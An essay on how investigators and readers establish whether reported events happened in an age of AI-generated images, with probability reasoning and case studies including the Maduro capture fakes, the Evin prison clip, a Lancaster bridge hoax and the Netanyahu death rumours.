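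They also argue that polish adds no evidence. Their main example is software that reconstructs what a person is looking at from brain activity. Suppose judges find 95 percent of genuine reconstructions realistic, and 90 percent of spurious ones. Genuine reconstructions are then only 1.06 times as likely to look realistic, so realism is practically no evidence. But if the test is to pick the image the person really saw out of 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90 percent of the time and a spurious one 1 percent, which makes the genuine one 90 times as likely to succeed. Likewise, a sharper video of the refinery is no better as evidence that it burned. It is more useful to check something a forger could not easily have prepared for, such as whether the smoke drifts with that afternoon's wind.

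Several convincing pieces of evidence can also count for little more than one. Kamitani and Shirakawa show that results which share a source of error stop adding evidence as they accumulate, and Harris notes that AI could mass-produce videos of a fictitious event that all agree with one another. The two views of Lewandowski were decisive because separate cameras had recorded the same moment. The refinery views independently corroborate each other only if the same forger could not have made both.

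### Is this an epistemic apocalypse?

*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) rejects the frequent predictions that deepfakes will cause reality to collapse. Habgood-Coote first argues that recordings never gave people knowledge on their own. He cites the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who observed that digital editing made news photographs easy to manipulate without destroying trust in them. People kept trusting them because news organisations treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. Habgood-Coote adds an argument from Sanford Goldberg, the philosopher behind the idea of coverage. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed and maintained it, much as someone who thinks "I would have heard" relies on reporters and editors. On this view, deepfakes make the already imperfect practice of learning from recordings somewhat less reliable. This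 is close to Fallis's position that videos lose information by degrees, and it conflicts with Rini's claim that they become a different kind of evidence.

The history supports him. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who passed off multiple exposures as photographs of spirits, the New York World asked who could ever trust a photograph again. Two years later Eugène Appert sold pictures of killings by the Paris Commune that he had assembled from street scenes, hired actors and the pasted-on heads of real Communards. He added dates and lists of names, and in the 1930s a historian still took the pictures for real photographs of staged scenes. Film-makers used toy boats to fake footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898, and that year the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody fakes.

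Newspapers had largely stopped faking photographs by the 1930s because of professional pressure, not because of a detection device. Reporters had already turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult, and press photographers followed them as they built a profession around accuracy. Habgood-Coote thinks similar pressure could work on deepfakes, and that the search for technical fixes has distracted people from trying it. *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* describes general suspicion of images as a return to a habit people needed before photography. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, accept that deepfakes may produce more false positives, but they draw on the study of animal signals to argue that signalling systems have ways of staying reliable despite cheats.

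Rini anticipated the comparison with older fakes. She argues that moving pictures grip people more than stills do, and that machine learning lets forgers quickly answer a challenge with a new video or flood the public with contradictory versions of the same event. Her most persuasive point is that people could check a suspicious photograph against video of the same moment, which may be partly why photographs stayed credible after Photoshop. There is no comparable check for video. Habgood-Coote suggests in reply that no source has to be the foundation, since people can check many imperfect sources against one another. That works as long as the sources are independent, and mass-produced fakes make independence harder to verify.

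Part of his case is out of date. In 2023 he could point to a clumsy deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky, whose head sat off-centre on its neck, and say that a good fake took skilled impersonators, large sets of images and a lot of computing power. Now a typed description is enough. His argument about norms can survive better fakes, but only if the people who make them are subject to those norms. Nobody can dismiss an anonymous account the way a newspaper could dismiss a photographer for faking a picture. Professional norms can therefore keep the fabrication rate low inside a vetted channel while it rises everywhere else.

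Many of the people who record important events are bystanders with no professional standing, so a society that believes only vetted sources will be slow to believe them. Rini notes that phone videos of police violence against Black Americans have allowed people to confront a public that would not have taken their word for it.

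## How do investigators show that a reported event never took place?

Open-source investigators refute fabricated events with much the same routine that newsrooms use to check bystanders' footage. They look for the earliest copy of a clip, check whether it is old footage with a new caption, and work out where and when someone recorded it. Then they look for other recordings and official records that should exist if the event had happened, and if possible they send someone to the place. Investigators can do the early steps online, but those steps mostly test the clip, and an event may have happened even if a clip of it is fake.

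### A fake picture of a real event

Donald Trump announced at 4:21 a.m. on 3 January 2026 that US forces had captured the president of Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro, according to CJR's *When to Publish News of War* (2026). In the hours before Trump released a picture of Maduro in custody, social media filled with pictures of soldiers and drug enforcement agents leading him away. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) reports that fact-checkers from European public broadcasters found Google's hidden AI watermark in many of them. According to PolitiFact, the analyst Tal Hagin traced one to an X user, who later wrote that he had made it with AI. Maduro wears different clothes in the photograph Trump eventually posted than in the fakes.

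The capture was real, although the pictures were fake. Proving that a picture is fake usually only removes the support it gave to the event. Someone who thought a raid 10 percent likely before seeing the picture should return to 10 percent, not zero, on learning that it is fake. She then needs other evidence, which in this case came from Trump's announcement and, later, genuine pictures.

Fact Crescendo's headline, *Viral Image of Maduro’s Arrest Is AI-Generated, Capture Is Real* (2026), covers both whether the image is authentic and whether the event happened. PolitiFact ends its check by saying that the images "do not depict real events". A hurried reader could conclude that Maduro had not been captured, although the article begins by confirming that US forces had captured him.

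EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* (2026) concludes that the first photo of a major news event is now more likely to be fake than real. It generalises from one raid and doesn't count other events, but the claim is plausible for events that few people can photograph. Someone with an image generator can fake a photo without access to the aircraft, while people who have access may wait hours before publishing anything.

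### Where did the clip come from?

The news agency AFP teaches journalists to begin by finding an image's first appearance. The date of that appearance can be enough to refute the caption. In October 2026 a man fell to his death at a theme park in Georgia, and people shared a picture of a man in midair beside the roller coaster. The fact-checking site Lead Stories found that the picture came from an AI-generated reel of imaginary theme park disasters posted more than a year earlier. CBS News' *Altered and misleading images proliferate on social media after Maduro's capture* describes a video that showed soldiers escorting Maduro off an aircraft and appeared online about 12 hours before he landed in New York.

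Many false clips are real footage with a false caption. Investigators look for the original with a reverse image search, which finds matching pictures online. Full Fact's *Israel-Iran misinformation is circulating online* traces a supposed Iranian drone strike on Tel Aviv to mirrored footage of Kyiv from October 2022. AAP's *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* explains that, after the raid on Venezuela, a photograph of "Maduro" in handcuffs turned out to show Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian politician arrested in 2022. Trump shared a video of Venezuelans supposedly celebrating in their underwear. AFP, carried by RNZ (2026), found that it showed students on a traditional run at the University of California, Los Angeles.

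Reverse image search is a good defence against recycled footage, because finding the original shows that the video doesn't depict the reported event. Footage of Kyiv in 2022 can't be footage of Tel Aviv in 2025. Failing to find an original is much weaker evidence that the footage is new. Flipping or recolouring a video can hide the match, and the earliest copy anyone finds may not be the first, because people delete posts. The method is a poor defence against synthetic media, since a newly generated video may have no original at all.

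### The right place and the wrong video

Geolocation means working out where someone recorded an image, usually by matching buildings, hills or coastlines with maps and other photographs. Chronolocation means working out when, from clues such as shadows, weather and leaves on trees. Either alone can refute a caption. In October 2026 Lead Stories matched the coastline in a video of crowded ships, supposedly in the Strait of Hormuz, to the port of Chittagong in Bangladesh. It also checked a video of street vendors supposedly selling goods looted from Paris shops. The vendors were in Madrid, and the video had been online since 11 October, six days before the Paris protests turned violent.

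A mismatch can show that a caption is false, but footage can match its caption and still be fake. Three staff members of the human rights organisation WITNESS warn of this in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*. One of their examples is a video of an Israeli strike on Evin Prison in Tehran.

Israel bombed Evin prison on 23 June 2025. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, shared a six-second black-and-white clip, apparently from a security camera, that showed the prison gate exploding. DW's *Viral Evin prison blast video is likely AI fake* (2025) reports that the New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used or referred to the clip and later removed it. DW compared the clip with a 2023 photograph of the gate and found the same tiles missing from the wall and the same shrubs bare in both. The shrubs should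 have had leaves in June, and pictures taken after the strike show leaves on the prison's trees and bushes. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, thought it likely that somebody had used AI to turn the old photograph into a video, although the clip was too compressed for proper forensic analysis.

The clip passed geolocation because the photograph showed the real gate. A fake made this way is about as likely to match the location as genuine footage, so the likelihood ratio of a match is close to 1. The shrubs exposed the fake only because the forger had used a winter picture, and a fake made from a summer picture might have passed that check too.

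As with Maduro, refuting the clip did not show that the event never happened, because other evidence established the strike. NZCity's *Video of explosion at Iran's Evin Prison suspected of AI manipulation* (2025), a report by Australia's ABC, mentions other videos of smoke around the prison that investigators could geolocate and verify. Israel and Iran both confirmed the attack.

A newsroom could not have told the fake video from the genuine ones by checking which was posted first. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the timeline in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, written for the Citizen Lab, a research group that studies online influence operations. The strikes lasted from 11:17 a.m. to 12:18 p.m. An account in a network of more than 50 fake profiles posted the fake video at 12:05, a minute before the first genuine video of the damage that the researchers could find on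 X. They judge that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network, partly because the fake appeared while bombs were still falling. That timing is weaker evidence of advance knowledge than they suggest, because the forger had 48 minutes after the first strike to animate a photograph. They also cite a second, professionally edited video that the same account posted within an hour of the last strike, which is harder to explain without preparation.

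Sometimes different methods give conflicting results that nobody can resolve. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video of a strike on Borhan Street in Tajrish. According to the WITNESS staff, one investigator worked out the coordinates of two explosions, while specialists in AI detection noticed blurring and a blast that affected motorcycles and pedestrians strangely. They could not say whether someone had altered the video, though the strike was well documented. This uncertainty would matter far more if the video were the only evidence of the strike.

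### Other recordings and records

Investigators can often avoid arguing about a doubtful clip by finding a better recording of the same moment. In October 2026 people shared a video in which Trump seemed to wave at nobody outside the White House. Lead Stories found longer versions and other camera angles, which showed the people he was waving at. It also checked a picture of a football fan who looked like the activist Charlie Kirk. In the television broadcast of the game, the fan had a moustache and curly hair.

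Investigators may also find no other recording of an event that dozens of people should have filmed. If a video shows an explosion in a crowded square and nobody else has posted footage of it by the next day, that is evidence that the explosion didn't happen. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people were there with phones and whether they could get online.

Official records can show that a person was somewhere else. In *Facebook users shared a supposed video of Trump at Walter Reed hospital*, Tuquero (2026) checked the video by contacting the hospital, a military facility near Washington, and consulting an interview that Trump gave CNBC on the day some of the posts appeared. An interview can only rule out the hours it covers, and a hospital may have reasons to protect a patient's privacy. Records can also expose a forged document. Lead Stories found that two Walmart receipts,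 which supposedly showed how prices had risen since 2002, gave the store an address in a Florida town that does not exist.

### Sending someone to the bridge

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District. Soon afterwards, a picture on social media appeared to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates* (Abo Marq, 2025) gives the fullest account. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30 and stopped all trains over the bridge while engineers inspected it. They found no damage, and the line fully reopened at about 02:00. A BBC reporter also went to the bridge and found it intact. The closure delayed 32 passenger and freight trains, with effects as far away as Scotland.

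Naomi Owusu, who runs a live publishing company, noticed unnaturally intense light, a house in the wrong place and a missing metal fence in the picture, but said that none of these details alone proved it was fake. Even conclusive proof would not have reopened the line, because Network Rail would still have needed to know whether the bridge was safe after an earthquake, as it had before its controllers saw the picture.

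The inspection directly addressed whether the bridge was damaged, because people who knew what damage would look like searched a limited area. A stranger's photograph of the intact bridge would have been no better as evidence than the original picture, since anyone could have generated that too. The engineers' report and the reporter's visit were credible because of who had gone and because the two were independent.

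In *Railways*, a parliamentary answer given on 22 December, the minister Lord Hendy (2025) said Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Staff slow or stop trains and send someone to inspect, while colleagues check drivers' reports, CCTV and structural monitoring systems. He said public reports can be useful but "do not replace evidence".

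This policy is sensible, but it lets a forger stop trains without convincing anyone. If controllers think there is a 1 percent chance that a bridge has partly collapsed, they should still keep trains off it. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* notes that anyone can upload a photograph, ask an AI system to make the bridge look as if it is falling down, and get the result in seconds. Even if the prankster spent five minutes on the picture, the closure lasted 18 times as long, took up an inspection team and delayed 32 trains. The same picture would have done much more harm at eight in the morning than it did at a quiet hour, when most of the traffic was freight and sleeper trains with time to catch up.

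The prankster did not pay for the bridge inspection. CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a note by a law firm, reports that nobody had verified the picture's source, and the British Transport Police told reporters that they were not investigating. The inspection established the bridge's condition for that night only, so a new picture after the next tremor would require another visit. Network Rail can reduce the cost of these checks by installing cameras and sensors in advance. A controller can then check the bridge in a minute, provided a camera shows the part that supposedly fell.

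### A coup in Paris

Five days after the Lancaster hoax, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted a fake news report of a coup in France on TikTok, and soon afterwards on Facebook. In the video, an AI-generated reporter stood near the Eiffel Tower and announced that an unnamed colonel had taken power. Misbar (2025) identifies the reporter's channel, "Live 24", as fictitious. Euronews' *Paris taken by a coup* (2025) reports over 12 million views, while Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'* reports over 16 million. Many of those viewers may not have believed the video.

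After seeing a fake video about a coup, an African head of state, whom President Emmanuel Macron did not name, sent him a Facebook message asking what was happening and saying he was very worried. heise online's *Fake news about coup* reports that Macron laughed at first. His officials asked Facebook to remove the video, and the company replied that it did not break its rules. Macron then called the company himself, but it still did not remove the video.

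The maker deleted the video after French journalists contacted him. He had apologised to *Le Monde* and said he didn't want to get into politics. But Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025) reports that he told AFP he had partly wanted to scare people. His main aim was to make money. The video earned him seven euros, less than the ten he charges for an hour's coaching in making AI videos.

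Anyone with good news coverage can very easily refute a report of a coup in Paris. The city is full of journalists and diplomats, and a colonel who seizes power has to tell soldiers, officials and foreign governments that he is in charge. He might shut down French television, but he could hardly silence every embassy and foreign newspaper, and he would have little reason to try. The worried message came five days after the video appeared. If there was a 99.9 percent chance that the world's press would have reported a real coup by then, the lack of reports cut the odds of a coup by a factor of 1,000. Someone who initially thought a coup 10 percent likely should then have put the probability at about 0.01 percent. Macron later gave direct evidence that he was still in office by taking questions from newspaper readers in Marseille as president.

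The head of state who took the video seriously may have found a coup less far-fetched than a viewer in Lyon would. The French Foreign Ministry's *Benin* (2025) condemned a real coup attempt in that country on 7 December, two days before the video appeared, and the armies of Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso had all seized power in recent years. His check was easy and sensible: he asked the man who had supposedly lost power. Few other viewers could do the same.

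### "No matching reports"

Fact-checkers regularly publish arguments from silence, and some are very strong. On 18 October 2026, a day after protests across France that included looting and clashes with police, an X user posted a video of the Eiffel Tower burning, with a caption blaming student protesters. Lead Stories' *Eiffel Tower Did NOT Burn, Fall Down During October 2026 Protests* (2026) cites live webcams that showed the tower intact two days later and the tower's website, which listed it as open. It adds that the tower's destruction would have been news all over the world, but that a Google News search for the tower's name found no reports of its collapse.

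The webcams alone refute the story, but the argument from silence is also sound by itself. The event would have been sudden and impossible to hide, reporters had two days to write about it, and the search was broad enough to find whatever they wrote. Lead Stories also explained why it would have expected reports, so readers can judge the argument.

A day earlier the site had used the same kind of argument much less convincingly. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Trump With Blond Giants Does NOT Show Real Event* (2026) concerns a silent clip of Trump in a cave with hieroglyphs, military personnel and two enormous blond figures. The fact-checkers searched Google News and Yahoo News for "Trump AND giants AND hieroglyphs" and found nothing. A journalist reporting such a meeting might well have written "aliens" or "cave carvings" instead, so the search could have missed a genuine report. A secret meeting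 might also have produced no reports at all. If the search had a 20 percent chance of finding coverage of a real meeting (a guess), finding nothing lowers the odds that the meeting happened by a factor of only 1.25. The conclusion is still right, because the story was very improbable to begin with and two AI detectors flagged the clip.

Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Melania, Barron Trump Being 'Rushed To Safety' Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports on 4 December that established outlets had no reports of the incident, more than ten weeks after the video appeared. An emergency involving the president's family would probably have reached the press by then, though security staff could have kept a brief one quiet. Lead Stories had stronger evidence when it found no trace of an alleged post in Trump's Truth Social account, because the account lists nearly everything he posts, apart from anything he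 has deleted. The evidence was weaker when the site noted that no established outlet had quoted Denzel Washington praising Trump in certain words, since actors say many things that newspapers don't print. Still, nobody could find a source for the quotation, which was a good reason not to believe it.

Fact-checkers could strengthen these arguments by stating which outlets would have reported the event, how soon, and what search would have found the report. They would also need to consider whether those outlets had a reason to wait. CJR reports that the New York Times and the Washington Post held back the story of the raid on Venezuela. Before Trump's announcement, a reader who took their silence as evidence that there was no raid would have been wrong.

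## Why did video fail to settle whether Netanyahu was alive?

In March 2026 social media users claimed that an Iranian missile had killed Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister. In principle, one reliable piece of evidence that he was alive after the supposed strike would refute the claim, because death is permanent. His office released one video after another, but many people online kept saying he was dead.

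### How the rumour grew

The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since 28 February. The Forward's *‘I’m alive!’* dates the supposed strike to 8 March. The fullest chronology, Tuquero's *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (2026), begins a day later, when people shared footage of a burning house and said a missile had killed Netanyahu's brother there. Full Fact's *Footage of US fire falsely claimed to show Netanyahu home* traces that footage to a fire in New Jersey. EBU's *False claims of assassinations and fires* reports that other users passed off film of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 as Netanyahu's house.

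Real events also fed the rumour. Two US envoys cancelled a trip to Israel, and Netanyahu missed a meeting with military leaders on 11 March. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, broke off a television interview because the president wanted him, and came back an hour and 45 minutes later. A post sharing the interview with the words "Netanyahu is dead" got 8.3 million views. In wartime, officials cancel trips and leave interviews for many reasons, so none of this was much more likely if Netanyahu was dead than if he was alive.

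Fabricated evidence followed. In one video, a man who looked like Netanyahu lay on a heap of rubble while two rescue workers merged into each other. An X account called "The Kremlin" posted a screenshot of what looked like a statement from Netanyahu's office saying his status was unconfirmed. Tuquero found only one version of the screenshot, no news reports of the statement, and a post on an unrelated subject from the office's real account that day.

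### Six fingers and a missing ring

On 12 March Netanyahu held his first press conference of the war, by video link. In one blurry frame his right hand seemed to have six fingers, a well-known flaw of older image generators. Chowdhury (2026) describes in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* how people concluded from this that the video was AI-generated and that he was therefore dead. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that one post along these lines drew nearly five million views.

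Both steps were wrong. Tuquero's *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference* (2026) finds five fingers on each hand in the full recording, and suggests that a trick of the light made part of his palm look like a sixth. Even a fake briefing would not have shown that he was dead, because an office might also fake a video of a leader who was ill or abroad. The briefing was fairly good evidence that he was alive, because he answered reporters' questions. A video prepared in advance could not have done that, though a live impersonation might have.

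Netanyahu's office followed it with three short clips. Tuquero, Chowdhury and All Israel News' *The AI wars* (2026) record what doubters found in them.

| Date | Clip | What doubters pointed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 March | Netanyahu buys coffee at the Sataf café outside Jerusalem, jokes about the rumours and shows his hands | The coffee doesn't spill or go down, his pocket seems to jump, and the till supposedly shows 2024 |
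| 16 March | He chats and poses for pictures with people outdoors | A ring vanishes from his finger in some frames |
| 17 March | He tells Mike Huckabee, the US ambassador, that he is alive | He says "ain't" |

A vanishing ring is weak evidence that a video is fake, because anyone who searches compressed footage for oddities will probably find one. A minute of video at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames. If each frame of a genuine video had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of looking wrong, a minute of it would have an 83 percent chance of containing at least one such frame.

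Some systems that people use to check claims repeated the mistake. Community Notes is X's crowd-sourced scheme for adding context to misleading posts. Chowdhury reports that a note on the outdoor video cited the ring and called the footage fake, and that notes with unfounded observations also appeared on the café video. X's chatbot, Grok, called the café clip a deepfake too. The OECD's *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-written summary describes the real videos as suspected deepfakes and cites a content creator "and other experts". A reader who found the same verdict in all three places might have thought each had reached it independently, but all three could have taken it from the same posts.

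Tal Hagin, the analyst who traced one of the fake Maduro pictures, told Chowdhury that he holds each claim to a "proportional standard of evidence". He said it takes much more to show that a video on an official government account is AI-generated than to show the same of a random TikTok video. I think this is right, because forging a prime minister's public appearances for weeks would require a great many people to stay silent, and a glitch is far too little evidence of that. Official accounts can still spread fakes, as Israel's foreign minister did nine months earlier when he shared the fake video of Evin prison. Alberto Fittarelli, who investigated that video, says in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) that Netanyahu's need to prove he was alive "shows that the risk cuts both ways".

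Hagin also noticed that when people learned that one of their clues was wrong, they moved on to the next without reconsidering the conclusion.

### Why a fourth video added so little

The doubters believed that Netanyahu's office was hiding his death with synthetic video, and every clip came from that office.

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Netanyahu is dead, and a 20 percent chance that his office would post convincing fakes if he were (both figures are invented). Suppose also that the office would certainly post something if he were alive. The first clip is then five times as likely if he is alive as if he is dead, so it lowers the chance that he is dead to about 2.2 percent. A second clip leaves that chance about the same, because an office that had faked one clip would be willing to fake another. A viewer who mistook four clips for independent evidence would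 multiply the odds that he is alive by 625 instead of 5. If the viewer had been sure from the start that the office would post fakes if he were dead, they would learn nothing even from the first clip.

Some doubters thought the clips made his death more likely. National Herald's *Amid AI videos and silence, questions linger over Netanyahu's status* asked why he didn't take questions from the international press if he was well. The Tribune's *Israel tries and fails to put Netanyahu death rumours to rest* reports that people asked why Israel was trying so hard if he was alive. These doubts would be fair if a living Netanyahu would normally have appeared in public, but he would probably have behaved much as he did. The Reuters report *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (Lubell and Elwelly, 2026) notes that he rarely holds news conferences, that he had also used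 a video link during the war of June 2025, and that emergency rules banned public gatherings.

### What the checks on the café video found

Analysts examined the café video most closely. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM, where Chowdhury's article appeared, sent it to WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams of experts. The teams ran lip-sync analysers, face-swap detectors and tools that track a person's movements and gaze. None found significant evidence of AI manipulation, and the verdict was that the video was very likely authentic. The experts attributed odd pixels around the cup to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket, and thought the blurred background probably came from a phone's portrait mode.

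GetReal Security, a detection company that Hany Farid co-founded, also found no signs of AI in the sound or the picture. V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione of Northwestern University got mixed results from the videos they analysed, but established that the date on the café's till was in 2026. Particle.news' *Fact-Checks Knock Down Viral Claims Netanyahu Is Dead or an AI Double* (2026) relays a German fact-check that gives the full date as 15 March 2026.

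Concluding that a video is real because no one found manipulation is an argument from silence. If the three teams together would catch 80 percent of fakes of this quality and clear nearly every genuine video (again, a guess), their verdict multiplies the odds that the video is real by about five. GetReal's result raises the odds further, but by less than another factor of five if its tools tend to miss the same fakes.

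The café provided better evidence. Tuquero matched the beams and shelves in the clip to a video that a design firm had posted in September 2025, and Lubell and Elwelly report that Reuters made a similar match from file pictures. As with the gate at Evin prison, a forger could have started from an old image, so the match alone proves little. But the café also posted its own photographs and videos of the visit that day, which Reuters used to confirm the date. A forger would have needed help from both the café and the prime minister's office. NDTV's *Ground Report* describes an Indian news crew's visit two days later, when the café was open as usual. Anyone else who could get there could also ask the staff whether they had served Netanyahu, and the answer would not depend on how the video looked.

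### "You are all witnesses"

Huckabee was a witness from outside Netanyahu's office. When Grok called their meeting AI-generated, he replied, "I should know. I was there." All Israel News reports that he posted another picture of the meeting. But he represented Israel's ally in the war, so a committed doubter could say he was part of the cover-up. It was harder to say that about Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator on the Foreign Relations Committee, because he was a fierce critic of Netanyahu and had little reason to protect him. Asked on 18 March whether the prime minister was dead, Van Hollen said no, though he was presumably relying on what others had told him.

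On 19 March Netanyahu met foreign reporters in person in Jerusalem, as the doubters had asked. The Forward quotes his opening words as "I am alive — and you are all witnesses". JNS's *Netanyahu* (2026) includes his answer to a question from JNS and a photograph of him at the event. Deccan Herald's *'First of all, I just want to say I’m alive'* (2026) mentions footage from CNN and other international outlets of journalists talking with him. Faking this would have required competing news organisations to lie together and go on lying. Even if the chance of that was 1 in 1,000, the viewer who had been stuck at a 2.2 percent chance that he was dead should now have lowered it to about 0.002 percent.

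Most people still saw the press conference on a screen, but it was stronger evidence than the clips because many people outside Netanyahu's control had been in the room. Their presence only helps a viewer who trusts at least some of them. IBTimes UK's *Is Netanyahu Alive?* covered the event under a headline about a "surprising detail" that suggested the use of AI, and the rumour persisted.

The claim that Netanyahu was dead became harder to maintain as the months passed, because a living prime minister keeps producing new evidence that he is alive. On 28 October, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a video that supposedly showed an attack on Netanyahu the day after Israel's election, but was actually footage of a Bulgarian politician in 2013. Anyone who believed the story of the attack had to accept that Netanyahu had survived the spring.

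### How many people were misled?

Chowdhury writes that the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the less people believed him, and that none of the three videos was enough. This may be true of the people posting about the videos, but it is too strong as a general conclusion. No established newsroom reported that he had died, and Bloomberg, Al Jazeera, Reuters and the *New York Times* had all covered what he said on 12 March. A reader who relied on outlets like these knew throughout that he was alive, and didn't need to inspect the videos for signs of fakery, such as the wrong number of fingers.

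The newsrooms' silence about a death was imperfect evidence that Netanyahu was alive. EBU explains that Israel's military censor forbids images that reveal the location of interceptor missiles or of military sites the enemy has hit, and suggests that this may have encouraged rumours of hidden damage. Reporters also had little or no access to Netanyahu on his wartime visits before 19 March. Both facts lower the chance that news of his death would have got out in the first few days. But his office would also have had to hide it from ministers, opponents and allies, and I doubt it could have done so for long.

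Many Iranians could not turn to trusted outlets. Mediaweek reports that state media, the only source available to many citizens during an internet blackout, had aired some of the rumours.

CoinDesk's *Polymarket’s 5-cent signal was the only thing that got the Netanyahu rumors right* (2026) argues that a betting market gave the best answer. A Polymarket contract that would pay a dollar if Netanyahu left office by 31 March traded at 4 to 5 cents throughout the rumours. The low price shows that few people were willing to bet on his departure, but it is weaker evidence that he was alive. The contract paid only if official sources or credible reporting confirmed that he was out, so it would have paid nothing if he had died and the death had stayed completely hidden. One well-known trader bet against a departure for that reason, without being certain that Netanyahu was alive. The headline is also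 unfair to the fact-checkers, who had been right from the first week.

The figures for the rumour's spread do not show how many people believed it. Tuquero cites a count of 218,580 appearances of "Netanyahu is dead" across six platforms from 9 to 17 March, but a search for that phrase also finds jokes, questions and denials. Some of the activity was coordinated. The Israeli company Cyabra attributed 145 million views in the war's first two weeks to networks of tens of thousands of pro-Iranian accounts, though their posts were about the war as a whole, not only the rumour. All Israel News says in its headline that "millions continue to believe" the rumour, but it cites no poll, and none appears to have been published.

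The nearest survey evidence comes from Sudan, where army supporters spread a rumour early in the civil war that the rival commander, Hemedti, had died and that footage of him was fake. In a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, 52.6 percent of the 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure (cited in Mohamed, *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, 2026). Sudan had far fewer trusted news outlets than most of Netanyahu's audience did, so the share who doubted Netanyahu's videos may well have been smaller. But doubt can be widespread even where news coverage is good. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults about a real shooting at the White House Correspondents' Dinner in April 2026, about a quarter thought somebody had staged it, and only 45 percent said it was real (reported by Ground News, 2026).

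## How can a real event be established once it is called fake?

Netanyahu could keep producing new evidence that he was alive, but someone trying to prove that a killing took place has only the traces it left and any records people made at the time. Russia's denial of the killings in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, is a useful baseline because it dates from 2022, before anyone could generate convincing video from a typed description.

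Russian troops held Bucha for most of March 2022 and left at the end of the month. In early April, videos and photographs showed dead civilians lying along Yablunska Street, some with their hands tied. Russia's defence ministry called the pictures a staged provocation, said its troops had left by 30 March, and suggested that the bodies had appeared only afterwards. On 4 April the New York Times published a comparison of the footage with satellite images from the American company Maxar. Dark shapes the size of a human body had appeared on the street between 9 and 11 March, in the same positions as the bodies in the footage. At least 11 of the dead had been there since 11 March, when Russia, by its own account, controlled the town.

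Russia's story could be true only if the street had been empty in mid-March, so a dated satellite image of bodies there was enough to refute it. The image was taken three weeks before anyone disputed the killings. It did not show who the killers were, and the newspaper did not name the paratroop regiment it held responsible until December, using security camera footage, intercepted phone calls and other records.

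People disputed three easily confused questions about the strike on the Minab school: whether it happened, who carried it out, and whether particular pictures of it were real.

### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Missiles hit it on the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the war and of the Iranian school week. Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) places the attack between 10:23, when a satellite image shows the school intact, and 11:47, when the first video of the attack appeared online. Local media, citing officials, put the strike at about 10:45, but Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, collected accounts from a teacher and several families that point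 to about 11:20. One mother said the school phoned at 11:08 to ask her to collect her daughter, and that her husband arrived just as the missile struck.

A video of a crowd outside the smoking building spread within hours. In New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), a journalist describes checking it. A reverse image search found no copy from before 28 February. The journalist then matched trees and the outline of the building to satellite images of the street beside the naval base. Two other investigators arrived at the same coordinates. The article treats the three results as independent, but they were not entirely independent, because the journalist saw somebody else's match on Telegram before finishing. This matters less because anyone can repeat the geolocation by comparing the video with the satellite images.

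Some X users said the video showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, and X's chatbot made the same mistake. DW found that footage from Peshawar looks entirely different.

Human Rights Watch verified 14 videos and photographs of the immediate aftermath and the rescue. One video shows the lines of a football pitch, a volleyball net and brightly painted walls beside the burning school. Satellite images from 4 March show that explosive weapons hit at least eight places in and around the compound, including the school. Because Iran had almost no internet access, the researchers could not safely speak to witnesses or families and had to rely on two people who had spoken to them. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* drew on 28 videos, 30 photographs, more than 30 satellite images, and interviews with three people outside the country who knew the town or the school. Sky later sent a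 reporter, Dominic Waghorn, to Minab, where he met survivors and bereaved families.

Old records also show that the building was a school. Satellite images show an inner wall separating it from the compound by September 2016 and a marked football pitch by August 2017. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found dozens of photographs of pupils that the school had published before the war. Nobody could have faked these records after the strike, because satellite companies and web archives already held copies.

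### Real graves and a generated burial

A few days after the strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how Iranian opposition accounts abroad immediately labelled the photograph AI-generated. Chatbots misidentified it as showing cemeteries in other countries. Later checks confirmed it was authentic.

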